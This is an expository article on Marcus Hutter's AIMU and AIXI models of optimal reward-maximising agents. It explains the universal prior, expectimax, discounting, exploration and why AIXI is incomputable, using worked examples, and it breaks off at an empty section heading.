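# AIXI and AIMU: Hutter's models of universally intelligent agents and their use in questions of agent identity

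## Agents, environments and the prior over programs

AIμ and AIξ are mathematical models of an agent that chooses its actions to maximize its expected reward. AIμ, also written AIMU, acts in a single environment whose probabilities it knows. AIξ, better known as AIXI, starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It averages over every environment that a computer program could produce, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Neither model is software, and no computer can calculate AIXI's actions exactly. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) presented AIXI as a proposal for what the problem of artificial intelligence is. He pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has precisely specified the driving problem.

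Marcus Hutter introduced both models in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Each name combines "AI" with the Greek letter for a probability distribution. μ (mu) is the true distribution of the environment, and ξ (xi) is the universal distribution used when the agent does not know μ. In a footnote, Hutter told readers to say "aixi" and to write AIXI where Greek letters are inconvenient. He developed the theory more fully in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter, Quarel and Catt published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. They describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, since it assumes less background and adds results from the intervening years.

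*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter paper from the same year as the report, describes AIξ as a combination of two older theories, for an agent that must act in a world it does not know. Decision theory gives the best action when the probabilities are known, as in backgammon. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction handles unknown probabilities, but only for an observer who cannot influence what happens, such as a weather forecaster. AIξ takes the loop of action and observation from decision theory and the weights on programs from Solomonoff.

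### One cycle of the loop

For example, an agent might face a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lamp that flashes green or red after each press. Green gives a reward of 1 and red gives 0. In the cycle at time step t, the agent outputs an action aₜ (it presses button 1), and the environment returns an observation oₜ (the lamp flashes green). The agent reads a reward r(oₜ) off the observation (here 1). The action and observation are added to the record of past cycles, and the next cycle starts with that longer record.

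The symbols and the spelling AIMU follow Laurent Orseau's *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014). Hutter writes the reward, which he called "credit" in 2000, as a separate part of the input. Separating it makes no real difference, because the observation can always include the reward. In Hutter's examples, an action might be a limb movement, an observation might be a camera image, and the reward might be +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing and 0 at every other moment.

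Hutter models the loop between agent and environment as a pair of Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The agent's machine writes its action on one shared tape. The environment's machine reads the action and writes an observation on a second shared tape, which the agent's machine then reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. This setup makes the strong assumption that nothing in the environment can inspect the agent's memory, edit it or switch the agent off. Apart from the reward, the two machines have symmetric roles. Hutter broke the symmetry because humans will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

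### Environment, history, policy and value

An environment, written ν (nu), is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given everything the agent has done and seen. In one possible environment for the box, button 1 produces green with probability 0.8 and button 0 produces it with probability 0.5. The letter μ (mu) denotes the environment the agent is actually in. The probabilities can express chance in the world or ignorance about a deterministic world. Hutter allows both readings and any mix of them, because the calculations are the same.

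The history, h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far, for example "1, green, 0, red", and is all the agent knows of its past. An environment may depend on the whole history. For example, the definitions allow a box whose lamp goes green only if the agent pressed button 0 exactly a hundred steps ago. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) avoids such cases by assuming that a compact current state contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter rejects this assumption because it would narrow the range of worlds in which the agent can operate.

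The agent never finds itself in the same situation twice, because each history is longer than the last. Even single inputs hardly ever recur at the scale Hutter has in mind. He imagines actions and inputs of about 2¹⁶ bits per cycle and a lifetime of about 2³² cycles (roughly four billion), which is far fewer than the 2^65536 possible combinations of action and input. The agent therefore cannot learn by counting how often one thing follows another, and needs some prior assumption about which regularities are plausible.

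A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Always press 1" is a policy, and so is "press the same button again after green, switch after red". A policy specifies much more than a plan does, because it fixes the agent's behaviour even in situations that may never arise.

The value of a policy π in an environment ν, from history h onward, is the expected sum of future discounted rewards:

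V(π, ν, h) = expected value of [ r(oₜ) + γ·r(oₜ₊₁) + γ²·r(oₜ₊₂) + … ]

In the box above, "always press 1" earns an expected 0.8 per step. With γ = 0.9, its value is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.8 × 10 = 8. The same calculation gives "always press 0" a value of 5. An agent that knows these probabilities has nothing left to learn and should press 1.

### Discounting

The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

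The technical purpose of the discount is to keep the sum of rewards finite. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Without a discount, two policies that collect reward forever could both have infinite value, so we could not rank them by value.

But γ also affects what the agent does, even when the environment stays the same. Suppose the agent gets a single press, and button 0 gives a reward of 1 immediately while button 1 gives a reward of 2 after a delay of two steps. At γ = 0.5 the delayed reward is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the agent presses button 0. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the agent presses button 1.

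Hutter's early papers give the agent a finite lifetime of m cycles, or a horizon, instead of γ. The horizon is the number of future cycles over which the agent adds up undiscounted rewards. Hutter uses chess to show why it must be long. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to prefer any move until the game is nearly finished. Hutter adds that this agent would still play very badly if each move earned a reward for the pieces left on the board. Setting γ = 0 makes the agent equally short-sighted. Hutter calls the horizon the one non-trivial choice that his definition of AIXI leaves open, and in the discounted version that choice is γ.

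### Program length as a measure of simplicity

So far this is ordinary decision theory, as Hutter acknowledges. The problem is harder when the agent does not know μ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces his answer to two old principles. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham's razor favours the simplest. One can follow both by keeping all of these hypotheses, giving the simpler ones more weight, and using Bayes' rule to update the weights as evidence comes in. This requires an exact definition of "simple".

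The definition uses a universal Turing machine, U, which can simulate any other Turing machine. U takes as input a description of some machine T, followed by T's own input, and produces what T would have produced. A modern computer running an interpreter does much the same within the limits of its memory. The definition also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that U can tell where a program ends. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this requirement.

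The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical string of one million coin flips has a complexity of about one million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

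K is not computable, and it depends on the choice of U. A computer can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has printed x so far, which gives an estimate of K that never rises. But it cannot, in general, establish that a shorter program still running will never print x. Hutter describes K as nearly independent of U, which is true in one sense. If an interpreter of c bits lets one machine imitate another, switching from the second machine to the first raises complexities by at most c. Although c hardly matters for very long strings, it can change the weights greatly, since a difference of 100 bits in length becomes a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Much of the later criticism of AIXI concerns this constant.

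### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's idea was to feed U with coin flips. Put a random string of bits on its input tape and ask how probable it is that the output starts with x. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), because ℓ flips must all land the right way. Adding these probabilities over the programs whose output starts with x gives the universal prior:

ξ(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output starts with x

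Each extra bit halves the weight a program contributes. A 10-bit program contributes 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, an 11-bit program contributes 2⁻¹¹, or 1/2048, and a 30-bit program contributes about a millionth as much as the 10-bit one. The total cannot exceed 1, because no program is the beginning of another. The four programs above have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

Observations then rule out programs that don't fit them. If the only programs are a 10-bit program that prints ones for ever and an 11-bit program that prints four ones and then zeros, both still fit after four ones. The next bit is then a one with probability 2/3, because the shorter program has twice the prior weight. If a zero arrives instead, that single observation rules out the 10-bit program and gives the 11-bit program all the weight, even though it started with less.

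The same scheme works for environments once the programs take the agent's actions as input and print observations. Each environment ν gets the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

and AIXI's universal mixture is the sum of all computable environments with these weights. Hutter gives a second form, which uses only deterministic programs q and weights each by its own length, 2^(−length of q). He argues that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. Noisy environments do not drop out of the second form, because a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

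The prior provably works for pure prediction. Let μ be any computable distribution that generates a sequence of bits. At each step, ξ and μ each assign a probability to the next bit, and the error is the squared difference between the two. Solomonoff showed that the expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence is at most ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the first term is about 35. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, and the bound is lower for simpler worlds. However, the proof applies to a predictor that only observes. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it actually takes, and good predictions about those do not guarantee good choices.

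### Why the probabilities can fall short of 1

Some programs print x and then either halt or compute forever without printing another symbol. They count towards ξ(x) but not towards ξ(x followed by 0) or ξ(x followed by 1), so those two values sum to less than ξ(x). A probability assignment whose total may fall short of 1 in this way is called a semimeasure.

Suppose three programs fit the string so far. One, of weight 1/8, will print 0 next. Another, also of weight 1/8, will print 1. The third, of weight 1/16, is stuck in a loop. The total weight is 5/16, so 0 and 1 each have probability 2/5, and the remaining 1/5 comes from the looping program. No algorithm can identify all the stuck programs, so they can't all be deleted beforehand. One can rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1, but Hutter notes that a program can then no longer approximate ξ from below.

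In 2003 he treated the shortfall as a flaw that one could accept or correct. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) argues that the missing probability is naturally read as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. The agent in the example would put its chance of receiving no further observation at 1/5. When the agent can choose between actions, the shortfall can differ from one action to another, since one button may send more of the surviving programs into a loop than the other does. On this reading, the agent assigns its own death a probability that depends on what it does next, even though its definition contains no concept of death.

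## AIMU: the best agent for a known environment

If the agent already knows its environment μ, it needs no prior over programs, and the only problem left is which action to take. AIMU is the agent that solves this problem best. At every history h, it follows the policy of highest value in μ:

AIMU = the policy π with the highest V(π, μ, h), at every history h

Hutter derives this definition from an easier case, a deterministic environment in which each policy leads to exactly one future. If the numbers of actions, observations and cycles are finite, so is the number of possible behaviours, and a program can find the best one by trying them all. He then assigns probabilities to many deterministic environments, drops those that contradict the history so far, and averages the future reward over the rest. Assuming that the environment is known is unrealistic, but it removes most of the difficulty.

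An agent that knows μ has the right probabilities, but it cannot foresee events. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives the example of blackjack, where a player can work out the odds of every card and still not know which card comes next.

### The recursive definition

The value of a policy is the expected reward of the current step plus γ times the value of what follows. Write μ(o | h, a) for the probability of observation o after history h and action a, and hao for the history that results. Then

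V(π, μ, h) = sum over o of μ(o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ · V(π, μ, hao) ], where a = π(h)

This is the discounted sum of rewards from before, with one factor of γ taken out of every reward after the first. AIMU's own value, written V*, puts the best available action in place of the one that π prescribes:

V*(μ, h) = maximum over a of { sum over o of μ(o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ · V*(μ, hao) ] }

At h, AIMU takes the action a that attains this maximum. Decision theorists call equations of this form Bellman equations, and usually write them for an environment with a limited set of states that the agent visits repeatedly. Hutter uses the complete history in place of the state. The equation requires the agent to have a single next observation, and this condition fails once an environment can copy agents.

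Two actions can have exactly the same expected reward, in which case any rule for choosing between them will do. Hutter suggests taking the first in some fixed order. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis about a browser demonstration of these agents, breaks ties at random. Strictly speaking, "AIMU" names a set of equally good policies, and a tie rule picks one of them.

### Expectimax

The recursion can be written out in full for an agent that lives for m cycles, because nothing is left to earn after the last one. Substituting the formula for V* into itself until it reaches cycle m gives

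max over a₁, sum over o₁, max over a₂, sum over o₂, …, max over aₘ, sum over oₘ of
[ r(o₁) + γ·r(o₂) + … + γ^(m−1)·r(oₘ) ] · μ(o₁…oₘ | a₁…aₘ)

This alternation of maximizing and averaging is called expectimax. The possible futures form a tree that branches for each action and then for each observation. The calculation starts at the tips and works back to the root, averaging over observations and taking the largest value over actions.

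The order of the maxima and averages affects the value. Suppose the environment shows the agent the result of a fair coin flip at step 1 and gives a reward of 1 at step 2 if the agent names the side that came up. Ignoring the discount, the expectimax value is 1, because the second maximum comes after the first average, so the agent can follow a policy that gives a different answer for each side. If both maxima came first, the agent would have to follow a plan fixed in advance, with the same answer for heads and tails, and the value would drop to 1/2.

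AIMU can be defined as picking the best whole policy or as picking the best action at each history. Hutter states as a theorem that both definitions give the same agent. Because a policy's action at one history doesn't restrict its action at any other, choosing the best action at every history, from the last cycle back to the first, produces a policy that no other can beat. This takes far less computation than comparing whole policies. With two actions, two observations and five cycles, a policy has to specify an action for each of 31 possible strings of past observations, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about two billion, while the expectimax tree has 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves.

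With an endless future, one lets m grow. If no single reward exceeds 1, discounting ensures that all rewards after the first m steps together add at most γ^m/(1 − γ) to the value. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that the written-out formula counts only histories that last the full m cycles. If the environment may stop early, the rewards earned before it stopped disappear from the sum as m grows. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives a tiny reward and lets the world continue for ever with no further reward. The recursive formula assigns the higher value to the first action, but the written-out formula assigns it to the second, so an agent using the written-out formula no longer maximizes expected reward.

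This problem doesn't arise for AIMU as long as μ's probabilities add up to 1, because the environment then continues with certainty and the two formulas agree. The universal mixture is only a semimeasure, so the two formulas can give different results for AIXI.

### Two levers

Suppose an environment has two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, regardless of what has happened before. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of environment a bandit, which Aslanides defines as an environment with a single state and a fixed distribution of rewards for each action.

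With γ = 0.9, a steady reward is again worth ten times its amount per step, so always pulling A is worth 5 and always pulling B is worth 7. To check that no other policy is better than always pulling B, we can put V* = 7 into the recursion. If the agent acts optimally after this step, pulling B now gives 0.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 7 and pulling A now gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. The maximum is 7, the value we assumed, so the equation holds and AIMU pulls B.

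AIMU gets nothing on 30% of its pulls, when lever A would have given it 0.5. An agent that could see the outcome of the next pull would get an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 per step, for a value of 8.5. AIMU is optimal only among policies, and no policy can do this because it chooses each action from the history alone, which doesn't include the next outcome. AIMU also keeps pulling B after five pulls in a row without a reward, since under μ the chance of a reward on the next pull is still 0.7.

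A small change to the environment makes the history relevant. Suppose lever B either always pays 1, with probability 0.7, or never pays. The odds on the first pull are the same as before, but that pull now reveals whether B will always pay. AIMU pulls B once, stays with it if it pays and moves to A if it does not. This policy is worth 10 if B pays and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if it does not, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 8.35.

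This agent has learned something about the lever in the everyday sense, but it had nothing to learn in the sense used in this literature, because μ already gave the probability of every sequence of payouts and the policy already contained the response to each. Expectimax counts the benefit of gaining information, so the agent needs no separate rule for exploration.

### Lifetimes, horizons and consistent plans

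The recursion works only if the agent will later want to do what it now plans to do. The term V*(μ, hao) is the value of acting optimally after hao, judged by the weights the agent puts on rewards now. If those weights change as the agent gets older, it may not act as planned after hao, and V*(μ, hao) will then be the wrong value to use.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call a way of weighting rewards time-consistent if, in every environment, an agent that reaches a given history takes the action it had planned for that history. People are often inconsistent. For example, many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

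An agent that counts only the next few rewards can do much worse. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can either wait or collect a reward that grows with every step of waiting: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead waits at the first step because 2/3 is more than 1/2, and waits at the second because 3/4 is more than 2/3. It always plans to collect at the following step, so it never collects and earns nothing.

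With γ = 0.9, collecting at the first, second, third or fourth step is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 or 0.583 when valued from the start, so the discounting agent plans to collect at the third step. When it gets there, collecting 0.75 immediately is still worth more than waiting one more step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it keeps to the plan.

An agent that adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed lifetime is also time-consistent. With a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, it waits until the last cycle and collects almost 1. The agent that waits forever does so because its cut-off moves one cycle later with each cycle that passes, instead of staying fixed.

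Fixed lifetimes and discounting can still lead to different behaviour. With the original levers, suppose the agent can spend one step, without reward, on a repair that permanently raises B's chance of giving a reward from 0.7 to 0.8. For the discounting agent, the repair is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, against 7 without it, so it makes the repair whatever its age. An agent with a fixed lifetime and n steps left compares 0.8 × (n − 1) with 0.7 × n. It makes the repair with ten steps left, is indifferent with eight, and declines with five. This is consistent, because it planned from the start to decline late in life. Lattimore and Hutter see two drawbacks in a fixed lifetime: someone has to know it in advance, and it rules out asking how the agent behaves in the long run.

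Lattimore and Hutter also prove that a weighting is time-consistent exactly when the agent's weights at any later age are proportional to its original weights for all the rewards still to come. Suppose a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, with d₀ for the current step, d₁ for the next, and so on. After one step, the rewards that had weights d₁, d₂, d₃ have weights d₀, d₁, d₂. The two lists are proportional only if each weight is the same fraction, γ, of the one before. Geometric discounting is therefore the only time-consistent scheme of this kind, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

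This justifies γ better than the need to keep sums finite does, but it doesn't determine γ's value. Lattimore and Hutter mention the interpretation that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and cares about nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.9, it would live for ten steps on average.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Game-playing programs commonly use the inconsistent scheme, searching a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games reward endless postponement. They also prove that an agent loses little value if its weighting is very close to a consistent one, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

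### What AIMU would cost to compute

If μ is known and computable, and everything else is finite, Hutter sees no difficulty in principle in calculating AIMU's next action. The practical difficulty is the size of the tree. With γ = 0.9, about 99% of the total weight falls on the next 44 steps. The lever environment has three branches per step (A gives a reward, B gives a reward, B gives none), so a tree of that depth has 3⁴⁴ tips, or about 10²¹. For inputs and outputs of the size Hutter has in mind, even the first step has too many branches to list.

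The levers need no such tree because every pull presents the same problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, reports that most discounted problems with recurring states have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so storing one action per state is enough. The levers have one state, so their policy is one action. AIMU in general has no such shortcut because its "states" are histories, which never recur.

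Leike and Hutter collect earlier results showing that planning gets much harder when part of the state is hidden. When the agent can see the state, the time needed to plan grows only polynomially with the number of states. When part of the state is hidden, merely deciding whether some policy exceeds a given value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to take exponential time. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the agent's actions never change the hidden part, as with the lever that is either good or dead.

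When the future is endless, AIMU is only limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but gives no signal when it has settled. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can still compute a policy whose value is within any chosen margin ε of AIMU's, provided that μ's probabilities add up to 1 and the discount is computable. The program cuts off the tree where the remaining weight is below ε/2 and computes the values in the part before the cutoff.

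This problem arises from possible ties between actions. Suppose a program can calculate the chance of a payout from lever B only digit by digit, and the first million digits are 0.5000…, the same as lever A's reward. A later digit might differ, or the two values might be exactly equal. If the program waits until it is certain, it may never choose, but if it stops early, it may pick the slightly worse lever. An arbitrary rule for breaking ties doesn't help, because the program must first establish that there is a tie. In practice this hardly matters, because the loss from stopping early can be made arbitrarily small and the size of the tree is a far greater obstacle.

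### Why the best policy has a name

AIMU is just the optimal policy for μ, but Aslanides introduces it as an agent in its own right to have a benchmark for agents that must learn. The theory of prediction uses the same kind of benchmark. Leike and Hutter recall that if a predictor that knows μ makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term proportional to the square root of E. Chance in the world makes some errors unavoidable for both predictors, and the additional errors in Solomonoff's method come from not knowing μ.

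The corresponding measure for agents is the gap between AIMU's value and the learner's in the same environment. Suppose a learner pulls lever A ten times before it switches to B for good. It gives up 0.2 on each of those pulls, or about 1.3 in total after discounting, so its value at the start is 5.7, compared with 7 for AIMU.

Most long-run comparisons instead start from the history the learner has reached, and by that measure the gap is zero from the eleventh step on. The benchmark is lenient in one respect: a learner that has permanently broken lever B also matches AIMU from then on, because AIMU in the same position would have no working lever B either. Aslanides makes this point about traps in general, which are situations of low reward with no way out, and advises treating such measures with some skepticism.

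AIMU cannot cope with a wrong μ, because it never explores to test μ and has no second hypothesis to fall back on. Suppose that lever B really pays with probability 0.2, but μ assigns it 0.7. The agent pulls B forever and gets a value of 2, when lever A would give 5. Even a thousand blanks in a row do not change its behaviour, because such a run is extremely improbable but still possible under μ, and the probability that the next pull pays remains 0.7.

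AIMU's optimality also covers only the environment it was built for. If lever B pays with probability 0.7, AIMU must pull B on the first step, and if B pays with probability 0.2, it must pull A. An agent that starts without knowing μ has to choose its first lever before it has seen anything, so it cannot match AIMU from the first step in both environments. If it pulls A first, its expected total reward in the first environment is at most 6.8, compared with AIMU's 7. If it pulls B first, its expected total in the second is at most 4.7, compared with AIMU's 5.

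## AIXI: the best agent under a mixture of all computable environments

An agent that does not know whether lever B pays with probability 0.7 or 0.2 cannot match AIMU in both cases, but it can pick the policy that does best on average over the two. AIXI does the same with every computable environment. Its definition is AIMU's, with the universal mixture ξ where μ stood:

AIXI = the policy π with the highest V(π, ξ, h), at every history h

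ξ can replace μ because a weighted average of environments is itself an environment. Like μ, ξ gives a probability for the next observation after any history and action, so the recursion and the expectimax formula still apply. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) points out that such an agent needs no separate learning mechanism, because learning is implicit in the use of a mixture.

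Unlike the probabilities of μ in AIMU, those of ξ can sum to less than 1, so Leike and Hutter do not treat AIXI as a special case of AIMU. They use the name AINU for the optimal agent in any environment ν, whether or not its probabilities sum to 1. Both AIMU and AIXI are cases of AINU.

### The sum over weighted environments

The value of a policy under ξ is the average of its values in the individual environments:

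V(π, ξ, h) = sum over ν of w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν after history h. The weights start in proportion to 2^(−K(ν)), and Bayes' rule changes them as observations come in:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here, ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the observations in h, given the actions in h, and ξ(h) is the weighted sum of those probabilities over all environments. An environment gains weight when it assigned the latest observation a higher probability than the mixture did.

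Suppose the agent gives weight 1/3 to the hypothesis that B pays with probability 0.7 and weight 2/3 to the hypothesis that it pays with probability 0.2. These would be the rescaled weights if the two hypotheses were the only candidates and the program for the 0.2 hypothesis were one bit shorter. The mixture's probability of a payout is 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.37. A payout raises the weight of the 0.7 hypothesis from 1/3 to 7/11 (about 0.64), and a blank lowers it to 3/19 (about 0.16). Five blanks in a row lower it from 1/3 to about 0.004. AIMU does not revise μ in response to observations, even when μ is wrong.

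AIXI must choose one policy for the whole sum. If it could use the best policy for each hypothesis, it would pull B in one case and A in the other, and its average value at γ = 0.9 would be 1/3 × 7 + 2/3 × 5 = 5.67. No policy reaches that figure, because the agent has to pull B to find out which case it is in.

The agent doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about which environment it is in. Each environment assigns probabilities to observations given actions, but not to the actions, so deciding to pull lever B doesn't change the weights until the agent observes the result. Self-AIXI, a later variant, also predicts its own actions, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on it.

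Formulas in this literature don't always show the updating. Veness and colleagues write AIXI in the expectimax form, where the quantity to maximise and average is

[ sum of future rewards ] · { sum over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(all observations, past and future | all actions) }

The starting weights are correct here because the probability that follows them also covers the past, so it already contains the factor ν(h). The divisor ξ(h) is missing, but it is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice.

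Orseau's *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* gives a shorter formula, the sum over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) times the value of the policy after history h. That value takes h as given, so nothing in the formula lowers the weight of an environment that predicted h badly. The formula is correct at the start, but after any later history it needs the updated weights w(ν | h) in place of 2^(−K(ν)). Taken literally, it would make an agent with two levers treat every pull as its first, so if lever B was worth trying once, the agent would keep trying it forever, whatever the results. Orseau clearly intends the updated weights, since he describes AIXI as predicting rewards from what is most probable given its history, so the printed formula is best read as shorthand.

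### Hutter's equation over programs

The other standard form replaces the weighted environments with deterministic programs. Hutter writes it in one line, for an agent that lives for m cycles and does not discount:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ, sum over oₖrₖ, …, max over aₘ, sum over oₘrₘ of
[ rₖ + … + rₘ ] · { sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ }

The current cycle is k, and Hutter writes the reward r separately from the observation o. The maxima and sums run only over cycle k and later, because earlier cycles have already happened. They alternate for the same reason as in AIMU's formula. "Arg max" gives the action that attains the maximum rather than the maximum itself. The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.

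The expression in curly brackets replaces μ. Each q is a program for the universal machine U, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the output of U when it runs q with the agent's actions as input. The sum includes only programs whose output is exactly o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The first k − 1 observation-reward pairs in that sequence are what the agent has observed, so a program that gets any of them wrong is permanently excluded. Among the remaining programs, shorter ones get more weight. The exponent uses the length of q rather than its complexity K(q). Hutter argues that this simpler expression is enough because, for every program q, another program behaves identically and has length K(q), up to a constant.

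The two-button box provides a small example of the equation. The agent has pressed button 1 once and seen green, and one cycle remains. Suppose there are only three programs: a 10-bit program that always prints red, an 11-bit program that prints green exactly when the agent presses 1, and a 12-bit program that prints green at first and afterwards only when the agent changes buttons. The 10-bit program is the shortest, but it is ruled out because it would have printed red. Pressing 1 again scores 2⁻¹¹, from the 11-bit program, and pressing 0 scores 2⁻¹², from the 12-bit program, so AIXI presses 1.

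This form can represent lever B even though a deterministic program cannot pay with probability 0.7. A program can contain a fixed list of payouts, and there are many such lists. Suppose one group of programs has lists that pay on 70% of pulls and another has lists that pay on 20%, with total weights of 1/3 and 2/3. A blank on the first pull eliminates every program whose list has a payout in that place. This leaves 30% of the first group's weight and 80% of the second's, which is 0.1 against 0.533, or 3 to 16. The first group's share is then 3/19, the same as Bayes' rule gave. The gradual loss of weight by a noisy environment in the first form therefore corresponds to a shrinking set of programs in the second.

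Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the two forms as "equivalent, but not necessarily equal". They agree up to a constant factor, which is enough for convergence theorems to carry over, but the two agents may still choose different actions when those actions have nearly equal values. Strictly speaking, there is one AIXI for each choice of U and the weights, and a bad choice can ruin the agent's behaviour.

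### How far AIXI explores

Like AIMU, AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It tries an uncertain action only if the expected gain in reward outweighs the reward given up. Expectimax includes this gain because it updates the weights along every possible future. When it evaluates a first pull of B, the 0.7 hypothesis has weight 7/11 in the branch where the lever gives a reward and 3/19 in the branch where it doesn't.

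Full AIXI would consider every computable hypothesis about the levers, but the agent with just two hypotheses about lever B shows the principle. Suppose it has two pulls left and does not discount. Pulling A twice has an expected reward of 1. The first pull of B has an expected reward of about 0.37. If that pull gives a reward, B's expected reward rises to 0.52, slightly better than A's, and if it fails the agent goes back to A. The total for trying B first is 0.37 + 0.37 × 0.52 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.87. Pulling A first and B second also gives about 0.87. The agent therefore pulls A twice and never tries B, even if B's true probability of giving a reward is 0.7.

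With an endless future and γ = 0.9, the same weights lead to the opposite choice. Always pulling A is worth 5. The agent could instead try B and switch to A for good if either of the first two pulls fails. This policy is worth about 6.12 if B pays with probability 0.7 and about 4.55 if B pays with probability 0.2. The weighted average is 1/3 × 6.12 + 2/3 × 4.55, or about 5.07, so trying B is better than always pulling A.

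The best policy does slightly better still. It leaves B if the first pull fails, but stays if the first pull succeeds and the second fails. The weight of the 0.7 hypothesis is then about 0.40, above the 1/3 at which B was already worth trying.

Changing either the discount or the weights can remove the incentive to try B. At γ = 0.5, A is worth 1. Even if one pull of B revealed its type for certain, trying it would be worth only 0.37 + 0.5 × (1/3 × 1.4 + 2/3 × 1), or about 0.93. With γ back at 0.9 but a starting weight of 1/10 on the 0.7 hypothesis, the same calculation gives 0.25 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.93, less than the 5 from A. The agent does not try B in either case.

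Even an agent that tries B can settle on A when B is better. If B gives a reward with probability 0.7, the first pull still fails 30% of the time. After such a failure the agent switches to A, and since pulls of A carry no information about B, the weight of the 0.7 hypothesis stays at 3/19 forever. From then on the agent's value is 5, while AIMU's is 7, even though the agent made the best choice at every step by its own weights.

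Good prediction does not prevent this. Veness and colleagues extend Solomonoff's bound to agents and show that, whatever actions the agent takes, the expected sum of squared differences between ξ's predictions and μ's is at most K(μ) · ln 2. But an agent that always pulls A learns nothing about B, even though it predicts every reward perfectly.

Veness and colleagues present the Bayesian approach as the well-known solution, in principle, to the conflict between exploring and collecting reward. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on bad priors, object that acting on a universal prior "does not lead to enough exploration". Both can be right, as the lever example shows, because AIXI explores exactly as much as its weights justify, which may be too little to find the best action in its actual environment.

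### Why no program can compute AIXI

No computer can evaluate the sum in AIXI's equation exactly, because no algorithm can identify all the programs that run forever. This alone does not prove that AIXI's *actions* are uncomputable, since one can often tell which of two numbers is larger without knowing either exactly.

Leike and Hutter prove that the actions are not computable either, for any choice of U. If some program did compute them, one could build an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment gives reward 0 until the agent first deviates from the program's prediction, and reward 1 at every step from then on. Since the environment is computable, it has some positive weight in ξ, say one in a billion.

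If AIXI is in this hostile environment, it receives no reward, because by assumption it always acts as the program predicts. Its predictions of what follows from the actions it takes become accurate, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards zero. The environment has predicted every observation correctly, so its weight never drops below one in a billion. Deviating would earn the full reward in that environment, so the expected value of deviating is always at least a billionth of the maximum. Eventually the expected value of continuing falls below that, and AIXI should deviate. This contradicts the assumption that the program computes what AIXI does.

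### Degrees of incomputability

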